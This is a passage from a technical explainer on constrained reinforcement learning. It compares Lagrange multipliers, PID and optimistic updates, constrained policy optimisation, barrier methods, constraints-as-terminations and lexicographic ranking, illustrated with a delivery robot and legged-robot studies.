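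The designer may not want such a mixture anyway. About half of the robot's saved policies drive fast on every run, and careful driving by another robot would not help a customer whose robot used one of them all day.

### How large a multiplier can get

Strong duality also limits the size of the best multipliers. Take any policy $\hat\pi$ that has slack of at least $s$ in every constraint. At the best multipliers $\lambda^*$, no policy's Lagrangian exceeds the best feasible reward $J_R^*$, so

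$$J_R^*\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}(\hat\pi,\lambda^*)\;\ge\;J_R(\hat\pi)+s\sum_k\lambda_k^*
\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad
\sum_k\lambda_k^*\;\le\;\frac{J_R^*-J_R(\hat\pi)}{s}$$

The sum of the multipliers is at most the reward that $\hat\pi$ gives up divided by its slack. Careful driving gives up 2 units of reward and has a slack of 0.09, so the robot's multiplier is at most $(8-6)/0.09=22.2$, which is also its exact value. Parking gives a weaker bound of $8/0.11=72.7$.

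A problem with little slack doesn't necessarily have large multipliers. Suppose the designer adds a lateness limit of 0.50 and later tightens it to 0.26. The largest slack available in both constraints at once falls from 0.066 to 0.0026. A designer who knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 10 would calculate a bound on the multipliers of about 150 in the first case and 3,800 in the second. Yet the best multipliers are the same in both cases, 22.2 for bumps and 0 for lateness, because the half-and-half policy is late on only a quarter of its runs, which is within both limits.

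At a lateness limit of 0.25, no policy has slack in both constraints, so the bound on the multipliers disappears. The multipliers 22.2 and 0 are still optimal, but so are infinitely many other pairs, such as 300 for bumps and 100 for lateness. The multipliers don't have to grow, but the limits no longer prevent them from growing.

Training is slower when it needs large multipliers. Paternain and colleagues derive an upper limit on the number of rounds that grows with the square of the distance between the starting multipliers and the best ones. If the multipliers start at zero and the best ones are ten times as large, the limit is a hundred times as high.

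### When no policy meets the limits

Now suppose the designer lowers the lateness limit to 0.20, which no policy or mixture of policies can meet together with the bump limit. Each multiplier is still a running total of excesses. Because the average excesses can't all shrink to zero, the multipliers grow without end.

Fast and careful driving score equally when $0.18\lambda_1-0.5\lambda_2=4$, where $\lambda_1$ is the multiplier for bumps and $\lambda_2$ the one for lateness. If the left side exceeds 4, training switches to careful driving, which lowers $\lambda_1$ and raises $\lambda_2$. If it is below 4, training switches to fast driving, which does the opposite. The multipliers therefore stay close to this line as they grow, and the 4 soon becomes negligible, so the ratio of $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_2$ approaches $0.5/0.18$, or about 2.78.

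With equal step sizes, the two average excesses must have this ratio as well. If the robot drives fast on a share $p$ of its runs, then

$$\frac{0.18p-0.09}{0.30-0.5p}=\frac{0.5}{0.18}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p\approx0.589$$

The robot drives fast on about 59% of its runs on average. It exceeds both limits, with 0.126 bumps per run against a limit of 0.11 and lateness of 0.206 against a limit of 0.20. With a step size of 10, the multipliers for bumps and lateness reach roughly 1,600 and 570 after 10,000 rounds. A fast run then receives a penalty of about 320 for its expected bumps and a reward of 10 for its delivery. The reward no longer influences the average policy, and the robot would settle on the same 59% if deliveries earned no reward.

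When the two limits can't both be met, the seemingly sensible compromise of driving fast on 59% of runs depends on the step sizes, which nobody chose for that purpose. If the multiplier for bumps had a step size ten times as large as the one for lateness, the robot would drive fast on only 54% of its runs. Bumps would fall to 0.118 and lateness would rise to 0.228. Adjusting what looks like a technical setting would therefore change how much each requirement is relaxed.

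The growing multipliers help identify which limits conflict. Their ratio of 2.78 to 1 lies within the range of weights used earlier to prove that these two limits conflict, so the multipliers approach a Farkas certificate. The multiplier for a constraint that plays no part in the conflict would not keep growing. If the robot also had a battery limit that every mode met easily, that limit's multiplier would fall to zero and stay there.

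Paternain and colleagues also note that an infeasible problem has infinite multipliers. But a growing multiplier does not reliably show that a neural network's problem is infeasible, because multipliers also grow when training is slow to find a feasible policy. To check, the designer can fix the ratio of the growing multipliers and train a new policy, with no other reward, to minimize the weighted sum of excesses. If the sum falls below zero, those weights do not prove a conflict. If it stays above zero, the designer has reason to suspect that those particular limits conflict, but not proof.

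A single limit can also remove all the slack. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) tested Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks on which earlier work had used a cost limit of 25. When the researchers lowered the limit to 0, training became unstable and never reached a reasonable reward. They were comparing these methods with their own, but the way the multiplier is updated also gives a reason to expect trouble. Each unsafe event raises the multiplier, and nothing lowers it, because a count of unsafe events can never fall below a limit of zero.

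### An impossible constraint, then five possible ones

Roy and colleagues tested how an impossible constraint affects a neural network by requiring their video game character never to touch the ground. They kept this constraint for 7.5 million steps, then replaced it with a feasible one for 2.5 million more. During the first phase, the multiplier rose throughout, the changes to the policy kept growing, and the network that predicts future rewards and costs became very inaccurate. The character's performance collapsed and did not recover after the constraint became feasible.

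Their remedy was to make the weights add up to 1. Each constraint has an adjustable number $z_k$, which rises when the policy breaks the constraint and falls when the policy meets it, and

$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0}+\sum_{j}e^{z_j}},\qquad \lambda_0=1-\sum_k\lambda_k$$

Here $a_0$ is a constant and $\lambda_0$ is the weight on the main reward. Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best. For the three-mode robot with its bump limit, a multiplier of 22.2 becomes a weight of about 0.96 on bumps and 0.04 on deliveries. With normalised weights, the game character's training remained stable throughout the impossible phase.

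Normalisation prevents the collapse, but an impossible constraint still takes almost all the weight, so the reward has almost no influence on training. Normalisation also hides a warning sign, because the constraint's weight levels off just below 1 instead of exploding. The ratio $\lambda_k/\lambda_0$ is the better quantity to watch because it still explodes.

The next experiment used five constraints that were all possible. The character had to reach a goal while obeying these limits on the share of its time spent in each condition:

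| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Off the ground | 40% |
| Looking away from the marker | 10% |
| In lava | 1% |
| Above the speed limit | 1% |
| Below the minimum energy level | 1% |

With one constraint at a time, the character learned both the task and the constraint within 3 million steps, although avoiding lava slowed it down much more than avoiding jumps. With all five constraints, the character obeyed every limit after 10 million steps but never learned to reach the goal, on average over five training runs with different random seeds. Ubisoft, the games company where Roy and Girgis did the work as interns, calls this behaviour overly conservative.

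The policy was feasible, so the multipliers had worked as designed. But almost any first attempt at reaching the goal would break some limit, and the small weight left on the main reward was not enough to outweigh the penalty. Normalisation may have contributed to this failure, since Roy and colleagues point out that it leaves little weight for the reward while the policy is still infeasible. They report no run with five constraints and ordinary multipliers, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

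They fixed this by adding a sixth constraint, that the character reach its goal in 99% of its runs. A character that stood around safely now violated a constraint too, and the weight on success rose until training passed through infeasible policies on the way to better ones. By the end of training, the character reached the goal and met all the limits.

Reaching the goal is rare early in training, so the success constraint gives little guidance by itself, but the main reward also includes small amounts for getting closer to the goal. Roy and colleagues therefore multiplied the main reward by $\lambda_0$ or the weight on the success constraint, whichever was larger. This further change, which they call a bootstrap constraint, gave the best results, and the character learned the task much faster.

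This result shows that adding a requirement can make training easier. The success constraint shrank the set of acceptable policies but made an acceptable one much easier to find. The result also proves that the original five limits were compatible with the task.

The method also worked in a much larger game world with uneven ground, buildings and jump pads, using four constraints and up to 50 million steps. Ubisoft says that this needed no changes to the settings of the Lagrangian part, but the settings printed in the paper differ. The step size for the multipliers was 0.03 in the small arena and 0.00005 in the large world. Training in the large world also adjusted the multipliers far more often, and the required success rate was 80% instead of 99%. Roy and colleagues had found in early trials that adjusting the multipliers very often, with data from outdated policies, made them overshoot.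 The method therefore avoided a search over penalty weights but still required someone to choose how the weights would be adjusted.

### Damping the oscillation with PID control

Oscillation can occur even when the policy changes gradually instead of jumping between extremes. Suppose training changes the robot's share of fast runs in proportion to how much more a fast run currently scores than a careful one. When the share is above half, the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier passes 22.2, the share starts to fall, but the multiplier keeps rising until the share is back at half. The multiplier is then at its highest, so the share keeps falling well below half, and the same thing happens in reverse.

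If both updates use the previous round's values, the swings also widen. With step sizes that make a full cycle last about 63 rounds, each cycle ends 37% further from the right answer than it began, until the share reaches 0 or 1.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the standard multiplier update as what control engineers call integral control, which responds only to the accumulated total of past errors. A badly tuned integral controller makes the system swing back and forth, with the controller a quarter of a cycle behind the error. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag between the cost and the multiplier in their own training runs.

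Engineers usually add two more terms, which gives proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. If $e_t=J_C(\pi_t)-d$ is the excess in round $t$, a simple version for one constraint is

$$\lambda_t=\max\Bigl(0,\;K_I\sum_{i\le t}e_i+K_P\,e_t+K_D\,(e_t-e_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

The first term is the standard multiplier. The second depends on the current excess, so it disappears as soon as the policy is back at the limit. The third depends on whether the policy is moving toward the limit, so it starts to increase the penalty before the policy gets there. The constants $K_I$, $K_P$ and $K_D$ set the strengths of the three terms.

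In the robot example, a proportional term ten times as strong as the integral term shrinks the swings by more than 95% in one cycle, and the robot settles into an even mix of fast and careful behaviour. This works only if the policy can randomise, both during training and afterwards. If training always jumps to the best policy for the current multiplier, even a PID controller can't produce a stable mixture.

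Stooke and colleagues show mathematically that the proportional term damps oscillations. An older approach, which penalizes the square of the excess, has a similar effect but also introduces a term that can work against the damping. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may cause instability. In one demonstration, a simulated robot pressed buttons under a cost limit of 200. Its costs oscillated throughout training with the standard update, but PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations of the limit.

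Proofs that the standard method converges assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier may let many policies break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. This matters most when violations during training do real damage, such as wearing out a physical robot's joints.

Other researchers have had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and a standard Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the average cost during training was 19.9 with no constraint, 16.7 with the standard method and 13.7 with PID control. However, the worst 1% of runs had costs above 83 with PID control and above 64 with the standard method. On another task, none of the Lagrangian methods converged. The paper promotes a different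 approach, so the researchers had less reason than Stooke and colleagues to find the best PID settings, but an engineer with a new problem may not find them either.

More recent work also modifies the update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) borrows another technique from control engineering, which estimates the combined effect of all disturbances on the cost and compensates for it. The standard and PID updates are special cases of this controller, which reduced oscillation in simulations. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses an older method, the augmented Lagrangian, which adds an extra penalty on violations. Its multipliers were steadier than standard ones, and the policy reached the safety limit sooner. Adding the extra penalty to a standard method did not slow training in a timing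 comparison on Safety Gym.

None of this helps if the limits conflict, because the integral term still adds up excesses that never average out to zero. The multipliers therefore keep growing, though more smoothly.

### Optimistic updates

A second way to damp the oscillation is to act on a forecast of the next gradient. The simplest forecast is that the gradient will change again by the same amount. If $g_t$ is the current gradient, the forecast for the next one is $g_t+(g_t-g_{t-1})$, so an optimistic update uses $2g_t-g_{t-1}$ in place of $g_t$. Using this rule for both the share of fast runs and the multiplier, with the same step sizes as before, turns the robot's outward spiral into an inward one. Each cycle ends about 27% closer to the right answer instead of 37% further away.

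The gradient for the multiplier is the excess, so at each step the optimistic rule adds both the excess and its latest change to the multiplier. Over time, those changes add up to the current excess. The rule is therefore a PID controller with no derivative term and equal gains on the proportional and integral terms, although its inventors derived it differently.

In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) studied optimistic updates for language models that must be helpful within a safety limit. They wanted a guarantee about the final model, because engineers release that one and have little use for a guarantee about the average of the models produced during training.

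They illustrate the difference with a choice between two actions. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing, but the system may choose the first at most 30% of the time. A small penalty discourages it from straying far from a reference policy. That policy already chooses the first action 30% of the time, so it is the best answer. The standard updates kept oscillating around this policy, while the optimistic updates approached it steadily.

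Their theorem covers policies that can take any form. It assumes that some policy has slack in every constraint, that the rewards are bounded, and that the reference policy gives every possible response at least some minimum probability. Under these assumptions, the last policy's distance from the best one shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The penalty for straying from the reference policy matters because it leaves only one best policy for each set of multipliers. The three-mode robot had no such penalty, so its best policy could jump from all fast to all careful.

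The guarantee is weaker for a neural network. The last policy ends up within some distance of the best one, and that distance depends on how accurately training carries out each update. Li and colleagues also assume that the network can express a policy that satisfies every constraint with room to spare, so the theorem does not apply when the constraints leave no such room.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with both kinds of update. The optimistic version met the safety limit with a competitive reward, and the standard version was less safe. However, they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard updates unstable. The experiment is good evidence that optimistic updates tolerate a poorly chosen step size, but it doesn't show whether they would beat standard updates with a carefully tuned step size.

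## Methods that limit each update or end the episode

Three other approaches avoid the running total that makes a Lagrange multiplier lag behind the policy. Constrained policy optimisation calculates at every update which changes to the network would keep each cost within its limit. Barrier methods add a penalty that steepens as a cost approaches its limit. The constraints-as-terminations method cuts off future reward when the system breaks a constraint.

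### Solving a small problem at every update

A small change to a network's parameters has roughly predictable effects on reward and cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, built a training method on this fact. Each update has three steps:

1. Run the current policy to estimate the gradient $g$ of the reward, the gradient $b_k$ of each cost, and the amount $c_k=J_{C_k}-d_k$ by which each cost exceeds its limit.
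2. Choose the parameter change $\Delta$ that should raise the reward most while bringing or keeping every cost within its limit.
3. Test the change on the collected data, and shorten it if it appears to break a constraint.

The second step solves this problem:

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_k+b_k^{\top}\Delta\le 0\;\text{ for every }k,\qquad \tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\le\delta$$

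The matrix $H$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's behaviour. The last condition keeps the new policy inside a trust region, a neighbourhood of the current policy in which the estimates are reliable. The constant $\delta$ sets the size of this region.

Suppose the three-mode robot never parks, its only parameter is the share of fast runs, and the trust region lets that share change by at most 10 percentage points per update. Under the bump limit of 0.11, a robot that drives fast on 30% of its runs moves to 40%, then to 50%, and stays there because any further increase would break the bump limit. With the standard multiplier update, the robot kept switching between all fast and all careful.

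The solution has the form

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\mu}H^{-1}\Bigl(g-\sum_k\nu_k b_k\Bigr)$$

where $\mu$ comes from the trust region and each $\nu_k$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Achiam and colleagues calculate these multipliers from scratch at every update, so there is no step size for them to tune. The expensive part is $H$, which has a row and a column for every parameter. Inverting it is impractical for a large network, so the method approximates $H^{-1}g$ and each $H^{-1}b_k$ separately. More constraints therefore mean more computation, and Kim and colleagues found that the time per update grew linearly with their number.

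If the robot starts at 90% fast runs, no change of 0.1 or less brings it within the bump limit, so the small problem has no solution. The method then ignores the reward and takes the largest step it can towards a lower cost:

$$\Delta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

This recovery step takes the robot to 80%, 70% and then 60%, from where an ordinary update can reach 50%.

The recovery formula covers only one constraint, as does every experiment in the 2017 paper. Suppose the designer adds the lateness limit of 0.20, which conflicts with the bump limit. A robot that drives fast on 55% of its runs breaks both limits, and reducing either bumps or lateness increases the other. Someone would have to decide which one the recovery step should reduce.

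Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on how far one update from a feasible policy can exceed a limit:

$$J_{C}(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected later cost. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If a step can cost at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.07. The bound also applies only to an average, so a designer who cannot accept a single bump would need an additional safeguard, such as a filter on the robot's actions.

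The method did much better in practice than this worst case. In tests on simulated robots, it kept the cost close to the limit for most of training, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often overshot or undershot. In one task, a four-legged robot had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. The Lagrangian method roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run, around update 350, and then the cost spiked. On the same task, a fixed penalty weight of 1 led to enormous costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

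### The Safety Gym comparison of 2019

Two years later, a broader test gave a different result. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym and trained several methods on its 18 constrained tasks, with three random seeds each. Their baselines were proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), two standard algorithms that ignore costs. The table scales each result so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the final policy exceeds the limit, and "cost during training" is the average cost per step over the whole of training:

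| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Constrained policy optimisation earned far more reward than the Lagrangian methods but removed less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the cost limit below every policy that meets it, so they judged the method's performance to be poor. They found this surprising. One of them, Achiam, was the lead author of the earlier paper that introduced the method.

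One plausible explanation is that each update starts afresh. If the method repeatedly overestimates how much its updates will reduce the cost, no running total builds up to correct the error.

The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the number of constraints, because Ray and colleagues combined all of each task's safety requirements into one constraint. Researchers still build on the 2017 method, for example in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), but Bista describes the earlier method as harder to implement than PPO with a multiplier.

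### Penalties that steepen near the limit

A barrier method adds the logarithm of each constraint's slack to the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)+\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\bigl(d_k-J_{C_k}(\pi)\bigr)$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the slack shrinks to zero, and the constant $t$ sets how close the policy must be to the limit before the penalty becomes severe. For small changes in the policy, the barrier acts like a penalty weight of $1/(t\times\text{slack})$. With $t=10$, the three-mode robot's penalty per bump is 1.1 when it always drives carefully and rises to 100 when its slack is 0.001.

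This gives the robot a single best mix of fast and careful runs, which no fixed penalty weight could do. The best mix is the one at which the barrier's penalty equals 22.2 per bump, the reward that the robot gains for each extra bump:

| $t$ | Share of fast runs | Reward | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 7.0 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 47.5% | 7.9 | 0.0045 |
| 100 | 49.75% | 7.99 | 0.00045 |

The robot always gives up a little reward to stay slightly inside the limit. It gives up less with a larger $t$, but then the penalty stays weak until the robot is almost at the limit.

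Kim and colleagues used a barrier method to train six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. They kept three reward terms, which were for following speed commands, saving torque and moving smoothly. Six of the 11 constraints limited how often something undesirable happened, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the body touching the ground. The other five limited averages, such as the average speed at which a foot slides on the ground.

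A randomly initialised policy breaks some of these limits, which makes the slack negative, and a negative number has no logarithm. An earlier remedy was to pick one violated constraint at a time and reduce its cost until the policy was feasible. Kim and colleagues considered this too inefficient for many constraints, so they let each limit follow the policy:

$$d_k^{(i)}=\max\bigl(d_k,\;J_{C_k}(\pi_i)+\alpha d_k\bigr)$$

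At update $i$, the temporary limit is the higher of the real limit and a value slightly above the current cost. With $\alpha=0.02$, an all-fast robot that causes 0.20 bumps per run would have a temporary limit of 0.2022. As the barrier pushes the cost down, the temporary limit falls with it until it reaches the real limit of 0.11. The reward still influences every update during this process.

If $t$ or $\alpha$ is too large, the barrier can be too weak to bring the policy back within its limits. While the policy is outside a real limit, its slack is $\alpha d_k$, so the barrier acts like a penalty weight of $1/(t\alpha d_k)$, and the reward can outweigh a small penalty. The experiments fit this explanation. With $t=100$ and $\alpha=0.02$, the test robot met all its limits. Multiplying either constant by ten made it break its limit of 0.35 on unwanted body movement, with values of 0.45 and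 0.44. Dividing $t$ by ten kept the robot far inside its limits, but it followed speed commands less well.

The extra constraints added almost no time to policy updates. Training also requires predicting the future total of each cost, which Kim and colleagues did using one network with a separate output for each cost. With ten constraints, this network had a tenth as many parameters as ten separate networks and took 0.23 seconds per update instead of 0.56.

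All seven robots stayed within their limits in simulation. Kim and colleagues then tested two of them on real terrain, including a hiking route. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from one robot, the costs for joint angle, speed and torque were all below 0.01, against limits of 0.025.

Several of the eleven constraints were easy to meet, so they are a less severe test of over-specification than their number suggests. In simulation, the torque cost never exceeded 0.004, against a limit of 0.025, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an untrained robot may already satisfy some constraints. The difficulty depends more on how much slack the limits leave than on how many limits there are.

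More recent methods also try to act before a violation happens. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) combines a barrier with an extra reward that accounts for the constraints, and reports fewer violations than with Lagrangian methods.

### Cutting off future reward

Designers often end a training run when a robot falls over, so that it loses any reward it could still have earned. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations", extended this idea to smaller violations. At each step they calculate a termination probability:

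$$\delta_t=\max_k\; p_k\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{v_{k,t}}{v_k^{\max}}\right)$$

Here $v_{k,t}$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds the $k$-th limit at step $t$, or zero if it is within the limit. The scale $v_k^{\max}$ is a moving average of the largest recent violation, and $p_k$ is the highest termination probability that the constraint can cause. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\prod_{t'=0}^{t}\gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\right)r_t\right]$$

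where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. A violation therefore shrinks the reward at that step and all later ones. The simulation itself carries on, so the robot can still learn how to recover.

Suppose a motor has a torque limit of 3 newton metres, the robot applies 4, and the largest recent violation is 2. The current violation is 1, half the largest, so with $p_k=0.05$ the termination probability is 0.025. After ten such steps in a row, 78% of the later reward remains. With $p_k=0.25$, only 26% remains.

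An engineer can add this method to PPO with a few lines of code, because it changes only the rewards and the record of when runs ended. It needs no extra network and almost no extra computation. Because it takes the maximum over the constraints, it penalizes breaking ten of them at once no more than breaking the worst one alone, but fixing any of the other nine brings no immediate benefit.

The rewards must be positive, because if future rewards were negative, a robot would get a higher total reward by breaking a constraint and ending the run. Designers can usually make the rewards positive by adding a constant to every reward.

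A more serious limitation is that the designer cannot specify how often violations may happen. Suppose the three-mode robot treats each run as one step with $\gamma=0.99$, and every bump cuts off future reward with the same probability. Below a probability of about 0.04, the best policy is to always be fast, and above it, the best policy is to always be careful. No probability makes the half-and-half policy the single best one, so this method has the same problem as a fixed penalty weight. Terminations suit limits that a robot should hardly ever break, such as a motor's maximum torque, and Chane-Sane and colleagues designed the method for such limits.

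### Starting outside the limits

An untrained policy usually breaks several constraints, so early training with any of the three methods can make little progress on the task. Ending episodes early can then remove nearly all the reward the system is supposed to learn from.

The problem grows quickly with the number of constraints. If an untrained robot had 60 constraints and broke each one independently on 5% of its steps, it would get through only about 5% of its steps without breaking any. Chane-Sane and colleagues had more than 60 constraint terms for Solo-12, a small four-legged robot. They compared several ways of enforcing them on flat ground in simulation, including P3O, which adds a penalty proportional to the violation and removes it once the policy meets the limit:

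| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| End the run at any violation | 0 | – |
| Terminations, every constraint hard from the start | 0 | – |
| P3O | 593 | 8% |
| Terminations with a tightening schedule | 683 | 0.5% |

The schedule made the difference between the second and last rows. Collisions of the knees or body and excessive foot forces were hard constraints, with $p_k=1$ throughout. The rest were soft constraints, whose $p_k$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that breaks no constraints effectively looks about 100 steps ahead, which is two seconds for Solo-12. If it breaks a soft constraint as badly as possible at every step, that horizon falls to about 17 steps at the start of the schedule and 4 at the end. Early in training, a robot that often breaks soft constraints can still learn that walking earns reward,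 and it has learned to walk by the time the penalty is severe.

This schedule tightens the limits whether or not the robot is ready. The temporary limits of Kim and colleagues tighten only as the policy improves, so they can stop tightening before they reach the real limits if the barrier is too weak.

A schedule does not help when a constraint is wrong for the situation. Chane-Sane and colleagues wanted Solo-12 to walk naturally, so some of their constraints limited its body tilt and hip angles. These made sense on flat ground, but a robot has to tilt to climb. When the constraints were active everywhere, the real robot got over the obstacles in 34% of attempts. When the researchers switched them off on rough ground during training, it succeeded in 79%. On a platform as high as the robot's body, success rose from 18% to 78%.

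Another version made following speed commands a constraint instead of a reward. Average success rose again, to 91%, but the robot exceeded its torque limit 1.7% of the time, up from 0.5%. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the robot explored riskier behaviour in this version to do the task. Roy and colleagues' video game character had also improved when success became a constraint.

Terminations also work with algorithms that reuse old data. *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) used this combination to train the Solo-12 robot from camera images, which take a lot of computation to simulate. The real robot cleared obstacles 1.5 times its own height.

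### Recent comparisons with more constraints

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, compared four methods on a simulated humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall. The robot had to walk within an energy limit and move its left and right sides symmetrically. With these two constraints and ten random seeds per method, the results were:

- PPO with Lagrange multipliers met the energy limit and learned fastest.
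- P3O met both limits but took longer.
- The barrier method broke the energy limit with one setting, and with a stronger one it met the limit but its runs ended sooner.
- CRPO, which improves the reward only when no constraint is broken and otherwise reduces one violated cost at random, met the limits but trained unstably.

They then added limits on self-collision, foot speed during contact and foot clearance, and retested all the methods except CRPO. Runs became much shorter with all three methods. P3O and the barrier method failed to meet the limit on foot speed, while the Lagrangian method came closer. None met the limit on self-collision. Removing constraints one at a time from the Lagrangian version made its runs longer again, but two constraints still worked best.

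This looks like a failure of training, because Huang and colleagues set the three new limits at values their two-constraint policy had already reached. That policy should have come close to meeting all five limits, though with almost no slack in the three new ones. Huang and colleagues also suggest other causes. The costs differed greatly in scale, and the network that predicted self-collisions may have lacked the information it needed. A humanoid also has less room for error than a four-legged robot, because its feet cover a smaller area of ground.

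The ranking of the methods is less certain than the general decline. The Lagrangian method adjusted its weights during training, while P3O and the barrier method used fixed coefficients that had been tuned little. Huang and colleagues do not mention the kind of temporary limits Kim and colleagues used to make a barrier work with 11 constraints. Kim and colleagues also found that their barrier method earned more reward than P3O and stayed further within the constraints.

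*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) favours terminations. It argues that they handle large sets of constraints with negligible overhead, while Lagrangian methods and methods that predict each constraint's cost become less stable as constraints accumulate. This is a judgement about earlier work, unsupported by measurements. Part of the argument is that such methods need a separate prediction for each constraint, but the shared network of Kim and colleagues makes those predictions with little computation.

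None of these robot studies tests terminations and Lagrange multipliers on the same task, so they do not establish which works better with many constraints. Terminations have handled the most constraints, but on a four-legged robot and with constraints that switched off when they interfered with the task. Even a few constraints remain difficult for humanoids. Huang and colleagues transferred their two-constraint policy to a real robot, where it used less than half the power of a policy trained with ordinary energy penalties. But *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), published seven months later, still describes constrained training for humanoid hardware as an open challenge.

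## Deciding which requirement gives way

The three-mode robot cannot keep both bumps to 0.11 per run and lateness to 0.20, so every mix of runs breaks at least one limit. If the designer does not choose which, the outcome depends on technical details of the training. Under Lagrange multipliers, for example, the robot's compromise of 59% fast runs depends on the step sizes. Designers can make the choice themselves by ranking the requirements or by setting a penalty for relaxing each one.

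### A strict ranking compared with a large weight

A lexicographic order ranks the requirements and uses a lower one only to choose between options that are equally good on all the higher ones. Dictionaries order words this way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

Suppose the robot's designer ranks the bump limit first, the lateness limit second and reward third. The best policy then follows in three steps:

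1. Keep the policies that exceed the bump limit by as little as possible. Many policies do not exceed it at all, so all of those remain.
2. Among these, keep the policies that exceed the lateness limit by as little as possible. The lowest lateness available is 0.25, and only the half-and-half policy achieves it.
3. Choose the policy with the highest reward. Only one is left, and it earns 8.

The robot causes exactly 0.11 bumps per run, which meets the bump limit, but it is late on 25% of its runs, which breaks the lateness limit. If the designer ranks lateness first, the robot drives fast on 60% of its runs. It then meets the lateness limit by being late on exactly 20% of all runs, but bumps rise to 0.128 per run. The reward is 8.4.

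A very large weight on the top requirement can sometimes give the same result. If the designer deducts 100 units of reward for each late arrival above the limit, any deduction of more than 300 for each bump above the limit makes the half-and-half policy the best. But the 300 threshold depends on how many late arrivals it takes to avoid a bump, which nobody knows for a real robot. A cautious designer might therefore choose a weight of a million. Near the limit, an error of 0.001 in the estimated number of bumps would then shift a policy's score by up to 1,000, a hundred times the reward for a fast run. This would make it very hard to detect any difference in reward during training.

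If the top requirement is to minimize bumps rather than keep them within a limit, no fixed weight on bumps is large enough to always reproduce the ranking. Always driving carefully causes 0.02 bumps per run and earns 6. Driving fast on 9.9% of runs and parking on the rest causes 0.0198 bumps and earns 0.99. The ranking prefers the second policy, but a weighted sum does so only if the weight on bumps is above 25,050. With 9.99% fast runs, the weight has to be above 250,050, and it grows without bound as the difference in bumps between the two policies shrinks.

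### A car that has to stop for pedestrians

Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya built a ranking into a training method in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*. The augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a penalty on the square of the excess. For a problem with a reward and several costs, it alternates between these two updates:

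$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)-\sum_k\frac{\rho_k}{2}\max\Bigl(0,\;e_k(\pi)+\frac{\lambda_k}{\rho_k}\Bigr)^{2},\qquad \lambda_k\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda_k+\rho_k\,e_k(\pi)\bigr)$$

Here $e_k(\pi)=J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k$ is the amount by which the policy exceeds the $k$-th limit, and $\rho_k$ sets the strength of the squared penalty.

Earlier work had shown that when the constraints of a convex problem conflict, this method approaches the solution of the closest feasible problem, which has the same objective but limits shifted by the smallest overall amount that makes them compatible. With equal strengths, the delivery robot would end up at the same 59% compromise as before. If the strength for bumps is 100 times the strength for lateness, the robot drives fast on 50.7% of its runs, and at 1,000 times it does so on 50.08%. As the ratio grows, the policy gets closer to the ranked answer of 50% but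 never reaches it.

Andrews and colleagues therefore let the ratio grow throughout training. They prove that the learned policy then approaches one that meets all the high-priority constraints, breaks the low-priority ones as little as possible and, within those limits, does best on the original objective. If all the constraints are compatible, the method solves the original problem. The proof relies on two conditions: the high-priority constraints can all be met together when the low-priority ones are ignored, and each round of training becomes accurate quickly enough.

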